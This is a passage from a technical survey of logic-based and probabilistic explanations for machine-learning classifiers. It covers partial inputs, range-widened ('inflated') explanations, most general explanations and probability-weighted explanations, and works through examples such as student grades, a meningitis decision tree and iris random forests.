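The result compares partial inputs with complete ones for the same type of classifier, so it does not guarantee that either can be explained quickly. It also covers only minimal explanations. Finding an explanation of the smallest possible size requires solving an optimisation problem over hitting sets, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes.

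Recent experiments on complete inputs show how much the difficulty of computing explanations depends on the model. In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) compared PyXAI, which relies on satisfiability solvers, with their own program, which uses a form of logic programming. They tested both on 100 inputs from each of 20 datasets, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. For single decision trees, both programs listed all the abductive and all the contrastive explanations for every input. For random forests of 100 trees, PyXAI found one abductive explanation for every input, but their own program did so for only 57.7%. PyXAI listed all the contrastive explanations for 42.6% of the random forest inputs, and their program did so for 6.4%.

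PyXAI's perfect score calls for some caution. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) left the program out of their comparison because of documented defects. They studied boosted trees, which add up numerical scores from many trees. On 21 tabular datasets, one explanation took 0.72 seconds on average and at most 14 seconds.

For images, however, a single explanation took more than an hour on average. Hu and colleagues measured this with boosted trees trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The deletion procedure tests every pixel, and each test may need nine solver calls, one for each rival digit, so an explanation can take as many as 7,056 calls. If half the pixels were missing, there would be half as many tests, but each would still involve the whole model.

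Changing the model made explanations much faster to compute. A rule ensemble adds up the scores of separate if-then rules instead of whole trees. With its scores rounded to two decimal places, it lost almost no accuracy, and an explanation took about 1,060 seconds. Rounding to one decimal place reduced this to 24 seconds but lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. The same coarser rounding hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees, and an explanation took 144 seconds on average. In all these cases the guarantee applies to the rounded model, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to use that model for the predictions as well.

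### Five decision trees with a wide target set

Béjar and colleagues tested their method on decision trees and report negligible running times. They trained one tree, with a maximum depth of eight, on each of five public datasets. They chose a set of classes to exclude and used all the others as the target set.

| Dataset | Excluded classes | Known features | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
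| Skin diseases | lichen planus | 7 | 2 |
| Student grades | grades from 0 to 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Insurance risk of cars | the "no risk" ratings | 4 | 2 |
| Soybean diseases | four rot diseases | 7 | 2 |
| Zoo animals | mammals | 7 | 2 |

The explanations are short. One known value out of six guarantees that the tree predicts a grade of at least 14, and two out of seven guarantee that it does not classify an animal as a mammal.

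However, we can learn little about missing data from the experiment because of how Béjar and colleagues chose the unknown features. They picked a leaf in each tree, treated every feature tested on the way to it as known, and marked the rest as unknown. An input with those known values reaches that leaf whatever its other features are, so the unknown values could not affect its class.

The short explanations must therefore have other causes. Some tests on a path may be redundant even for the exact class, and a wide target set makes more of them redundant. In the skin and zoo datasets, the target set includes every class but one. Béjar and colleagues do not report how long the explanations would be for the single class at the leaf, so the effect of widening the target set is unclear. They also give only one explanation per tree, for one leaf, which is too few to show what is typical.

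They also didn't test the explanations on people. They take it as generally accepted that shorter explanations are easier to understand, and cite George Miller's 1956 article on the limits of human information processing. An explanation with two features may well be easier to understand than one with seven, but the shorter explanation also answers a broader question. A farmer may want to know which disease the soybeans have, not just that it isn't one of four kinds of rot.

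### A diagnosis of meningitis without symptoms

The method's most persuasive use is an audit of a published decision tree. Lelis, Guzmán and Belmonte (2020) designed the tree to decide whether patients with suspected meningitis have the meningococcal form of the disease. It uses the patient's sex, the zone where they live, whether they are older than 5, and six symptoms: vomiting, headache, stiff neck, seizures, coma and petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin).

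Béjar and colleagues asked whether the tree could diagnose meningococcal disease in a patient with none of these symptoms. For each leaf with that diagnosis, they marked the symptoms present on the path as unknown and kept the other values. If those values still guaranteed the diagnosis, the symptoms were not necessary for it, and they used the deletion procedure to find which values were responsible.

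One path describes a boy or man older than 5 who lives in zone 2, an urban area, and is vomiting but has no other symptom. The diagnosis still follows when vomiting is marked as unknown, and the explanation consists of four values: older than 5, male, zone 2 and no headache. Headache is the only symptom in the explanation, and he does not have it. Every patient with these four values gets the diagnosis, whether or not he has any of the other five symptoms.

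Other paths gave even odder results. On one, the patient's zone and being over 5 are sufficient for the diagnosis, so it depends on no symptom. On another, being over 5 and not vomiting is sufficient. Béjar and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been very unbalanced, the learning algorithm may have been at fault, or the features may omit something critical. They also checked whether someone had swapped the two branches of the vomiting test, and found that swapping them back would not remove the problem.

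These findings are facts about the tree that anyone with a copy can verify, but they are hard to spot by eye because the first path involves all nine features. The audit did not strictly need a theory of missing data. A standard explanation of the complete input would have revealed the same thing if the deletion procedure had tried to drop vomiting first. Marking the symptoms as unknown is a convenient way to ask for explanations that don't use them.

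The flaw's danger in practice is less certain. The tree is meant for suspected cases, and a patient with no symptoms would rarely be suspected of having the disease. The audit treats every combination of values as possible, although Béjar and colleagues' definitions also allow domain constraints that exclude some. But the first result does not depend on such unlikely patients. It also covers a man who comes to hospital with a stiff neck, which has no influence on his diagnosis.

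### When every class is possible

Béjar and colleagues exclude inputs that leave every class possible. For such an input, the deletion procedure would drop every feature and return the empty set.

With only two classes, the known values either guarantee the prediction or leave both classes possible. The method of Béjar and colleagues explains only the guaranteed predictions, although the inputs that leave both classes possible matter most. For example, a loan applicant whose missing income decides between approval and refusal gets no explanation, even if the known values make refusal far more likely. Their experiments used datasets with several classes, where a target set can contain more than one class and still be informative. Weighting completions by probability is one way to handle inputs that leave both classes possible.

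The same limit appears in ExplAIner, the query language of Arenas and colleagues for classifiers with two classes. Its two tests are written AllPos(x), for "all completions of x are positive", and AllNeg(x), for "all are negative". For a complete input x, the language defines a sufficient set as a partial input y that meets three conditions:

- y contains only values from x;
- if AllPos(x), then AllPos(y);
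- if AllNeg(x), then AllNeg(y).

The definition requires x to be complete. Without this requirement, x could have both positive and negative completions. AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x) would then both be false, so the last two conditions would hold automatically, and any selection of known values, even an empty one, would count as an explanation. Adding the condition that AllPos(x) or AllNeg(x) is true fixes this. The query then works for partial inputs, but only when the missing values cannot affect the prediction, as in the approach of Béjar and colleagues.

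Such a language lets users combine criteria without anyone writing a new algorithm for each combination. They might ask for an explanation with as few features as possible, or for one that is minimal when gender is left out of the comparison. Arenas and colleagues prove that no query in an earlier language, FOIL, can define the explanations with the fewest features, even for decision trees. They also prove that some FOIL queries are so complex that, under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of calls to a satisfiability solver would not be enough to answer them.

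ExplAIner adds a way to compare how many features two partial inputs specify, and restricts how queries can combine "for all" and "there exists". As a result, checking whether a proposed explanation satisfies a given query takes a fixed number of solver calls, however large the model is. Finding an explanation can be harder than checking one, so Arenas and colleagues also define a narrower language, Opt-FOIL, for finding them. Its algorithm finds any partial input that satisfies the query, then repeatedly uses the solver to find a better one until none exists. They prove that the number of improvements grows only polynomially with the number of features.

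Both results assume that AllPos and AllNeg can be tested in polynomial time. This is true of decision trees and of the logic circuits whose completions can be counted in one pass. No such test is known for random forests and neural networks, so for these models a query language makes it easier to state what an explanation should be, but not to compute one.

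## Explaining with ranges of values

The explanation {Q, R} for the student with the lost exam script, (5, u, 5, 8), applies only to students with exactly 5 in the quiz and exactly 8 in the project. A classmate with 5.5 in the quiz and the same project mark is just as certain to get a B, but the explanation does not cover him.

Izza and colleagues proposed inflated explanations to remove this limitation. An inflated explanation replaces each single value with a set of values that is as large as possible. For the student with (5, 10, 5, 8), they obtain the rule

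if Q is from 0 to 6.6 and R is from 7 to 8.8, then the grade is B.

The wider rule also shows how each mark matters. No quiz mark is too low for a B, so the quiz is in the explanation only because a higher mark could raise the grade to an A. The project mark has both a lower and an upper limit.

For the definition, take an abductive explanation W of a complete input v with class c. An inflated explanation gives each feature i in W a set Eᵢ of values that includes vᵢ, such that

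for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for all i in W, then κ(x) = c,

and adding any further value to any of the sets would break this guarantee.

Widening never removes a feature from W. If Eᵢ could grow to the whole domain of feature i, the other features would guarantee the class without it, and W would not be minimal. A yes/no feature therefore cannot widen, because adding its other value would complete its domain. Inflation only helps with features that have at least three values.

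### Widening one feature at a time

The procedure starts with the single values of an abductive explanation and goes through its features in some order. If a feature's values have no natural order, the procedure tests each remaining value in turn and adds it if the guarantee still holds.

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a list of rules that rates drivers by accident risk. Adults are not a risk. Juniors and seniors are a risk if their car is red, blue, green or black, but not if it is silver or white. For a junior with a red car, the abductive explanation contains both age group and colour. The procedure first widens the age group, adding "senior" but rejecting "adult" because it would change the prediction. It then tests the other five colours for both juniors and seniors, and adds blue, green and black. Inflating the explanation increases its coverage from one to eight of the 18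 possible inputs.

For an ordered feature such as a mark, the procedure first tests whether the range can extend to the end of the domain. If not, it extends the range in small steps until one of them breaks the guarantee, and then undoes that step. With a step of 0.2, the student's ranges widen as follows:

| Change | Least favourable values of the other marks | Outcome | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
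| raise Q | X = 10, H = 10 | 6.6 gives a score of 8.98, 6.8 gives 9.04 | 6.6 |
| lower Q | X = 0, H = 0 | R = 8 secures the B even at Q = 0 | 0 |
| raise R | any | 8.8 gives a B, 9 gives an A | 8.8 |
| lower R | Q = 0, X = 0, H = 0 | 7 gives a B, 6.8 gives a C | 7 |

The exact upper limits are just under 6.67 and just under 9, so these ranges are maximal only to within one step. (In one place, Izza and colleagues give 3.4 as the lower limit for Q, but the table shows that it is 0.)

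Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, criticise the reliance on a step size because small steps require many checks, while a large step can overshoot and leave the range narrow. With a step of 2, for example, the procedure would try to raise the quiz mark from 5 to 7, fail, and leave the upper limit at 5. Their method, Onestep, uses an optimisation solver to find each limit directly. For the quiz mark, this amounts to solving 0.3Q + 7 = 9, which gives an upper limit of 6.67.

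Izza and colleagues had already suggested a simpler remedy, binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the limit. Finding the upper limit for Q to within 0.001 takes 1,667 checks with the step-by-step search and about 13 with binary search between 5 and 10.

Models built from decision trees need no step size, because they only compare a feature with a finite number of thresholds. For example, a forest of three trees that classifies iris flowers compares petal width with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65 cm. If petal widths run from 0 to 3 cm, these thresholds divide them into four intervals, and the forest cannot distinguish two widths in the same interval. The procedure can therefore add whole intervals, just as it adds colours, and the resulting ranges are exactly maximal.

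### The cost of widening

Izza and colleagues tested the procedure in 2023 on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 public datasets. Widening an explanation took 7.11 seconds on average. It took much longer on one breast cancer dataset, wpbc, where the average was 144.48 seconds. Without that dataset, the overall average would have been about 3.4 seconds.

They conclude that inflated explanations do not take much longer to compute than plain ones. This was true on many of the datasets, but not on those where the forests used many thresholds. On wpbc, finding a plain explanation took only 0.80 seconds. On a dataset of spoken vowels, finding the plain explanation took 1.28 seconds and widening it took 28.05. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, states that inflation does not change the complexity of computing an explanation. That is compatible with these times, because inflation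 uses the same kind of check but needs more checks when there are more values to try.

The procedure could not widen any explanations on the mofn-3-7-10, threeOf9 and xd6 datasets. All three appear to be artificial problems with only yes/no features, in which case no method could have widened their explanations.

On half of the datasets, widening added more than 100 values or intervals on average. This number depends on how finely the forest divides each domain, so it does not measure how wide the ranges became. The version of the paper published in 2024 also compares how much of the feature space the plain and inflated explanations cover. The inflated explanations covered about 7 times as much for a dataset on lending and 5 × 10³⁸ times as much for one on textures. Explanations for the texture data contain about 23 features, and making each range 50 times as wide is enough to produce a ratio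 of that size. An explanation can therefore cover vastly more inputs than before and still cover only a tiny part of the feature space.

### Values that are only roughly known

Izza and colleagues start from a complete input and make no claim about missing values. But their definition implies that an inflated explanation covers every input whose possible values all lie within its ranges, even if the exact values are unknown.

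Suppose a teacher knows only that a student's quiz mark was between 4 and 6 and her project mark between 7.5 and 8.5. The rule above still guarantees a B. The exam and homework marks can be completely unknown because a feature that an explanation omits can take any value in its domain. Ranges can therefore represent partial knowledge of a value, whereas a partially specified input treats each value as either exact or entirely unknown.

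An input outside the ranges may also have a guaranteed class. If the quiz mark is between 6 and 8 and the other marks are X = 5, H = 5 and R = 8, the weighted sum is at most 5.9 and the grade is certainly a B. This student is not covered because the rule has to hold even for someone with full marks in the exam and the homework. Checking the input directly is a better way to find out whether a class is guaranteed, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's algorithm for decision trees does this when an input contains ranges. The inflated explanation then gives the reason.

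### The order of widening

Widening also works for a partially specified input with a target set, since the unknown features are free from the start. For the student whose project nobody has marked, (5, 10, 5, u), the explanation of "B or better" is {Q, X}. With the homework and project marks both at 0, the guarantee requires 0.3Q + 0.6X to be at least 7. Her marks bring this sum to 7.5, which leaves half a point to spare, and whichever feature the procedure widens first uses all of it:

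| Widened first | Range of Q | Range of X | Share of all pairs (Q, X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | about 3.33 to 10 | exactly 10 | 0% |
| X | 5 to 10 | about 9.17 to 10 | 4.2% |

Both rules are correct and neither can be widened, but they would lead students to different conclusions solely because of the order. A student who sees the first would conclude that the exam had to be perfect, while one who sees the second would conclude that the quiz mark could not have been any lower.

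Rocha Filho and colleagues respond with a second method, Twostep, which at first limits how far the ranges of certain features can expand, leaving room for the others. This makes the ranges more balanced but does not guarantee the best result. In tests on linear classifiers and neural networks with 12 datasets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more instances than Onestep's, while computing time rose by 55.65%.

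### Finding the most general explanation

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, look instead for the explanation that covers as much of the feature space as possible. They measure the coverage of a set of ranges by multiplying the share of its domain that each range takes up:

coverage(E) = |E₁|/|D₁| × |E₂|/|D₂| × … × |Eₘ|/|Dₘ|.

A feature left out of the explanation contributes a factor of 1. By this measure, widening X first is the better choice for the student with the unmarked project, and no other pair of ranges that includes her marks does better.

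The measure can also be used to choose between explanations with different features. The student with (10, 10, 5, 9) has two abductive explanations for her A, {R} and {Q, X}. The first widens to "R is at least 9" and covers 10% of the feature space. The second cannot widen, because when the homework mark is 0, only full marks in both the quiz and the exam bring the weighted sum to 9.

Multiplying lengths treats all values as equally likely and counts combinations that may never occur. Izza and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the length of each range with the share of training examples whose value falls within it. This accounts for how common different values are, but multiplying the shares still treats the features as independent. If tall people in the data are usually heavy, for example, the product understates the share of people who are both.

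#### Two solvers

The algorithm uses one solver to propose ranges and another to look for counterexamples. The first solver picks the ranges with the highest coverage that include the input and satisfy all the constraints added so far. The second searches these ranges for an input with a different class. If it finds one, the algorithm adds a constraint that excludes this counterexample, and the first solver proposes new ranges.

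For example, the forest of three trees for iris flowers predicts setosa for a flower with sepals 6.0 cm long and 3.5 cm wide and petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide. Two trees vote for setosa and one for versicolor. With no constraints yet, the proposer first suggests the full domain of every feature. Suppose the checker then finds a flower that differs only in having a petal width of 0.8 cm and is classified as versicolor. To exclude it, the proposer has to limit petal width to at most 0.75 cm, the threshold between the two flowers' petal widths, and it leaves the other features free. The checker now finds no counterexample, because two of the trees vote for setosa at any such width. The final explanation covers a quarter of the feature space.

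Every correct set of ranges satisfies all the constraints, so the proposer's search includes all of them. Because the search finds none larger, the result has the highest possible coverage. In the worst case, however, the number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of values per feature.

By definition, an inflated explanation restricts only the features of an abductive explanation, but the algorithm's search does not enforce this. Suppose a classifier has two features from 0 to 10 and outputs yes if the first is below 1 or if both are below 9. For the input (0, 0), the only abductive explanation contains just the first feature. Widening that feature's range to "below 1" covers 10% of the feature space. But the search maximizes coverage, so it would return "both below 9", which covers 81% but restricts a second feature that the explanation does not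 need.

#### Encodings and results

Izza and colleagues compare three ways to write the proposer's task. The simplest uses a yes/no variable for every possible range of every feature, weighted by the logarithm of that range's share of the domain. Logarithms turn the product of these shares into a sum, which a MaxSAT solver can maximise while satisfying the constraints. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of thresholds.

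A second encoding adds variables for the lower and upper limits of each range, which makes the constraints much shorter. In the iris example, the counterexample adds only the condition that the upper limit for petal width is at most 0.75. The last encoding expresses the same limits as linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, for an integer programming solver.

The tests on random forests used 12 numerical datasets with 25 inputs each, and a limit of 15 minutes per input. The simple MaxSAT encoding ran out of time on 68 of the 300 inputs and the one with limits on 34. The integer programming solver finished all 300, in 33 seconds on average. Ordinary inflation took less than a second. For six of the datasets, the average coverage and the time needed for the most general explanation were:

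| Dataset | Inflated explanation | Most general explanation | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders (bupa) | 0.39% | 4.20% | 13.02 |
| Appendicitis | 5.30% | 18.44% | 97.23 |
| Banknotes | 11.84% | 24.11% | 20.98 |
| Wine | 1.51% | 3.49% | 196.06 |
| Iris flowers | 9.65% | 9.85% | 0.63 |
| Cars | 52.42% | 53.61% | 0.14 |

On half of the 12 datasets, the search at least doubled the average coverage. On the iris flower and car datasets, ordinary inflation was already close to the maximum. The gain also varied widely between inputs. For one input in a protein dataset (ecoli), the most general explanation covered 6,350 times as much as the ordinary one. For boosted trees, average coverage at least doubled on five of the 12 datasets, and the most general explanations covered between 2.2% and 26.9% of the feature space. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*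 (2025) adds an encoding for random forests in which each tree contributes a score for every class instead of a single vote.

Izza and colleagues argue that someone who gets only one explanation should get the one that applies most broadly, because it is the most likely to seem sensible. They did not test this on people, but their results show that widening the ranges in an arbitrary order can give a needlessly narrow explanation.

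### Keeping all the ranges

Another response to the problem of order is to keep every possible rule. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that predicts yes for people under 18 with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, for people from 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27, and for people aged 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. For someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28, widening age first gives "at least 18, with a BMI of at least 27". Widening BMI first gives "at least 40, with a BMI of at least 25". The general reason for the prediction joins the two rules with an "or".

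*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) defines the general reason as the weakest condition that guarantees the class and consists only of statements that are true of the input, such as "BMI is at least 27", joined by "and" and "or". Darwiche points out that without the restriction to such statements, the weakest condition would be the definition of the class itself, which is the same for every input in the class and so explains nothing about this one. Inflation can lead to the same outcome. The rule for the junior with the red car covers every driver the classifier labels a risk, so a senior with a black car would get the same explanation.

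Ji and Darwiche also give an equivalent test. An input satisfies the general reason exactly when it gets the same class as the explained input and keeps that class no matter which of its values are replaced with the explained input's. For example, the student with (5, 10, 5, 8) and another with (8, 5, 5, 8) both get a B. So would anyone whose marks were a mixture of theirs, since the highest weighted sum a mixture can have is 8.9. The second student therefore satisfies the general reason for the first student's grade, although his quiz mark of 8 is outside the inflated range.

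He does satisfy a different rule, which requires Q below 8.33, H at most 5, and R from 7 to just under 9. This rule also guarantees a B and cannot be widened, but it restricts the homework mark only to allow a higher quiz mark. Ji and Darwiche exclude such rules from what they call general sufficient reasons by requiring that no valid rule uses only some of the same features. When every feature has finitely many values, the rules that remain are the inflated explanations. Excluding the other rules loses some information, and they prove that joining all the general sufficient reasons with "or" does not always recover the full general reason. For decision trees and related graphs, they give a formula for the general reason and an algorithm that extracts the individual rules from it.

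Ranges can also reveal differences between classifiers that don't show up in plain explanations. Ji and Darwiche describe two classifiers that both classify a patient as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55 and overweight, and has blood type A. Both classifiers have the same plain explanations, one of which is her age and blood type. But the first classifier would give the same result for anyone over 55 with type A or B, and the second for anyone over 55 with type A or O.

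### Ranges for contrastive explanations

Inflation can also supply the new values that contrastive explanations leave out. Izza and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for people who are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, {age} and {weight} are both contrastive explanations. Their inflated versions narrow the possible changes to ages below 60 and weights below 80 kg, respectively.

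The most general abductive explanation for this patient is an age from 60 to 80 and a weight from 80 to 150 kg. No contrastive range overlaps the abductive range for the same feature. This extends the duality between the two kinds of explanation from features to values. Every inflated abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every inflated contrastive one, and their ranges for that feature do not overlap. If the ranges overlapped on every feature, some input would satisfy both explanations, and its prediction would have to both stay the same and change.

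The argument needs an extra assumption, because the definition of an inflated contrastive explanation only requires that some values in its ranges change the prediction. Ages from 20 to 65 would also meet this definition, although a patient aged 62 remains at high risk. Izza and colleagues made the assumption explicit in 2025, stating that the duality holds if the contrastive ranges contain no such redundant values.

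Ji and Darwiche's general necessary reasons always provide the stronger guarantee. One such reason for Susan, under the first classifier, is "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". To violate it, she would need type O and a weight that is normal or too low, and either weight would reverse the prediction. The corresponding plain explanation guarantees only that some change to both features would reverse the prediction, and some of the six ways to change both have no effect.

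In 2024 experiments by Izza and colleagues, inflated contrastive explanations were also faster to compute than abductive ones. The contrastive explanations took less than a second on average for all but two datasets, and 2.25 seconds for the slowest.

### Relationships that ranges cannot express

A range limits each feature separately, but in many classifiers a higher value of one feature can make up for a lower value of another. For the student with the unmarked project, the exact condition on the quiz and exam marks is 0.3Q + 0.6X ≥ 7, so two more points in the quiz make up for one point less in the exam. This condition covers 11.1% of all pairs of marks. The best pair of ranges that includes her marks covers 4.2% and does not show the trade-off.

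In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of range-based methods in general, and also object that the result depends on the order in which the ranges are widened. They propose that an explanation can be any logical formula over the features that guarantees the class. To find one, they use a solver to prove that the network cannot assign a different class to the given input. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a more general condition on the features that still rules out every other class.

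Labbaf and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. Ranges took 40 solver calls and 0.53 seconds per patient on average, while interpolation took one call and 0.04 seconds. They had to write their own version of the range method for neural networks, and they strictly limited how many times it tried to widen each range, so its ranges may be narrower than necessary. Even so, neither kind of explanation consistently contained the other.

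Formulas are harder to read than ranges. Explanations from interpolation contained 51 inequalities on average, while those from the range method contained about nine conditions. Removing every superfluous inequality from the explanations of one interpolation variant left about four, but this took 17 seconds per patient.

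## Weighting completions by their probability

A student has 7 in the quiz and 8 in the project, but her exam and homework marks are missing, so the input is (7, u, u, 8). The project mark guarantees her at least a B. She gets an A only if the weighted sum reaches 9, which requires at least 9.8 in the exam and at least 9 in the homework. If all combinations of the two missing marks are equally likely, the chance of an A is 1 in 1,200. A method that requires certainty must still report both grades as possible, and it cannot explain why she should expect a B.

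The same rare case lengthens explanations even when every mark is known. For the marks (7, 10, 5, 8), the only abductive explanation of the B is {Q, H, R}. Homework makes up a tenth of the weighted sum, and it appears in the explanation only because Q = 7 and R = 8 leave that 1 in 1,200 chance of an A. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that exact explanations are often criticized for this rigidity and can become too large or too uninformative to be useful. If completions are weighted by probability, a very unlikely one no longer blocks a prediction or adds a feature to its explanation.

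Probabilities also help when there are only two classes and the known values guarantee neither, so no exact explanation exists. If a loan applicant's missing income could change the decision, a probabilistic method can give the probability of refusal, say 97%, and identify which known values make it so high.

### Average output or most likely class

Every method of this kind needs a distribution Pr(v | z), which gives the probability of each completion v of the input z. The expected prediction uses it to average the classifier's numerical output f, such as a score or the estimated probability of a class:

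EP(z) = the sum of Pr(v | z) × f(v) over all completions v of z.

The same-decision probability ignores the numerical output and adds up the probabilities of the completions that get a particular class c:

SDP(z, c) = the sum of Pr(v | z) over all completions v of z with κ(v) = c.

For real-valued features, integrals replace the sums. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) takes the second measure from work by Arthur Choi, Adnan Darwiche and colleagues. It starts from a complete input and lets c be that input's class. When values are actually missing, there is no such class, so the user has to choose c.

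The two measures can give different classes. Suppose the student with (5, 10, 5, u) learns that her project mark will be 8.5 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Her expected score is 9.1, which is enough for an A, but she is more likely to get a B.

Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction, partly because the same-decision probability doesn't account for how confident the classifier is. If the classifier's decision is yes whenever its output is at least 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same, although a doctor would treat a patient with a 51% chance of cancer differently from one with a 99% chance.

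Another reason to use the average score rather than the same-decision probability is computing time. A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many trees, and the average total is the sum of the trees' averages, so a program can average each tree separately. The same-decision probability depends on how often the total crosses the threshold, so the program has to consider all the trees together. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models.

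A high expected prediction does put a floor under the same-decision probability. If t is the threshold for a yes and U is the highest output that any completion can get, then Wang and colleagues prove that

SDP > (EP − t) / (U − t).

With t = 0.5 and U = 1, an average output of 0.9 means that the classifier's decision is yes with a probability above 0.8. An average of 0.6 guarantees only a probability above 0.2. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every completion classified as yes has the output U and every completion classified as no has an output just below t.

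In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) had already used the expected prediction to classify inputs with missing values. They worked with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability but contains no information about how likely the feature values are. They therefore learned a naive Bayes distribution that agrees with the given classifier on complete inputs. In a naive Bayes model, each feature contributes one factor to the probability of a class, so averaging over a missing feature only requires leaving out its factor. This method outperformed standard imputation when features were missing at prediction time.

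### The distribution can decide the answer

For the student with (5, 10, 5, u), the weighted sum is 8 and only the project mark is missing. If every project mark from 0 to 10 is equally likely, she gets a B with probability 0.9 and an A with probability 0.1. Her expected score is 8.2, slightly more than the 8 she would get with an average project mark of 5, because the project mark can raise her score but not lower it.

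Now suppose that project marks are spread evenly between 8 and 10. The two grades are then equally likely, and the expected score is 9, even though the classifier and her known marks are the same as before. This second assumption may well be more realistic for someone with full marks in the exam, but we can't determine that from the classifier.

Past records can be used to estimate how probable each completion is. Wang and colleagues fit the training data with a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can quickly compute the probability of any partial input. In *Marformer*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to output a distribution for each missing value given whatever values are known. During training, they hide some of the known values and train the network to give them a high probability. If several values are missing, the network can draw a value for one, treat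 it as known, and predict the next, which preserves the relationships between them. On three kinds of synthetic data, the network could match or beat classical methods, even when those methods started with the correct family of models.

Singh and colleagues argue that a decision-maker needs such distributions rather than single estimates, because the distributions show how risky each action is and whether another measurement is worth taking. However, their justification for the training method holds only if values are missing completely at random, which would not be the case if doctors ordered a scan only for patients with symptoms.

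Experiments show that the choice of distribution can matter a lot. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* tests Anchors, the heuristic method that estimates a rule's reach by sampling, on decision trees, with a target of rules that hold for 95% of inputs. On a tree for chess endgames, rules based on samples from the training data had 7.9 features on average and held for only 69.4% of the feature space. With uniform samples, the rules had 3.6 features and held for 97.3%. But rules can also miss the target for other reasons. For a tree that recognises letters, they held for 71.3% of the feature space with training data and 66.3% with uniform samples.

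### Explanations with a threshold

A probabilistic abductive explanation relaxes the definition of a sufficient set. The user chooses a threshold δ, such as 0.95, and a set W of features qualifies if

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in W) ≥ δ.

The explanation is again a qualifying set that contains no smaller qualifying set. If every input has a positive probability, the definition with δ = 1 is equivalent to the exact definition.

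If marks are uniformly distributed, a threshold of 0.995 reduces the explanation for the student with (7, 10, 5, 8) from {Q, H, R} to {Q, R}, which gives a B with a probability above 0.999. At a threshold of 0.99, the project mark alone is enough, since 99.07% of students with an 8 in the project get a B.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* also treats all inputs as equally likely, so the probability is the share of completions that get class c. For decision trees, these completions are easy to count because every full input ends at exactly one leaf. The number of completions that reach a leaf is the product of the numbers of values its path allows for each free feature. In one example with 32 possible inputs, an exact explanation needs two features. Fixing only one of them leaves 16 completions, of which 3 + 3 + 9 = 15 reach leaves with class c, so this feature alone explains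 the prediction at any threshold up to 15/16 = 0.9375.

Béjar and colleagues extend the condition to partially specified inputs with a target set T. For a set W of known features, it becomes

Pr(κ(x) ∈ T | xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in W) ≥ δ.

They only conjecture that existing methods for computing probabilistic explanations carry over to this version.

For (5, 10, 5, u) with uniform marks, T = {B} and δ = 0.9, the explanation is {Q, X}. Fixing these two marks makes the probability of exactly a B 0.9, whatever one assumes about homework. Fixing only the exam mark gives 0.63, and fixing only the quiz mark gives 0.32. The exact method found the same pair for "B or better", so the two marks also guarantee at least a B. If project marks are uniform between 8 and 10, no set of known marks gives a B a probability above 0.5.

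Wang and colleagues fix the maximum length of the explanation instead of the threshold. Among all sets of at most k features, they look for the set with the highest expected prediction for the class and break ties in favour of the set whose values are most probable. The tie-break also removes superfluous features, because a set of values is never more probable than a smaller set it contains. Their program builds explanations one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each size, so it may miss the best explanation.

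### Why deleting one feature at a time can fail

With exact explanations, fixing another feature can never destroy a guarantee. With probabilities, it can make the prediction less likely. Take a classifier with two yes/no features that outputs yes if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0, and the input (1, 1), which gets a yes. If all four inputs are equally likely, the probabilities are:

| Fixed features | Completions | Probability of yes |
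|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| none | 4 | 0.75 |

Fixing x₂ lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.5, because x₂ = 1 counts against a yes. At a threshold of 0.7, the empty set qualifies, but the deletion procedure won't find it if x₁ is tested first. The procedure keeps x₁ because x₂ alone gives only 0.5, then drops x₂ and returns {x₁}. Once x₂ is gone, x₁ is superfluous too, but the procedure never tests it again.

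For this reason, researchers often settle for a locally minimal explanation, from which no single feature can be dropped. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* proposes finding one with a single pass of the deletion procedure, but the example shows that one pass can leave a feature that could still be dropped. Repeating the pass until it drops nothing always produces a locally minimal explanation.

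A locally minimal explanation can still be much too long. Suppose a classifier takes two digits from 0 to 9 and outputs yes if both are 0 or neither is. For the input (0, 0), fixing only one digit gives a yes with probability 0.1, so neither can be dropped alone. Dropping both raises the probability to 0.82, because 82 of the 100 possible inputs get a yes.

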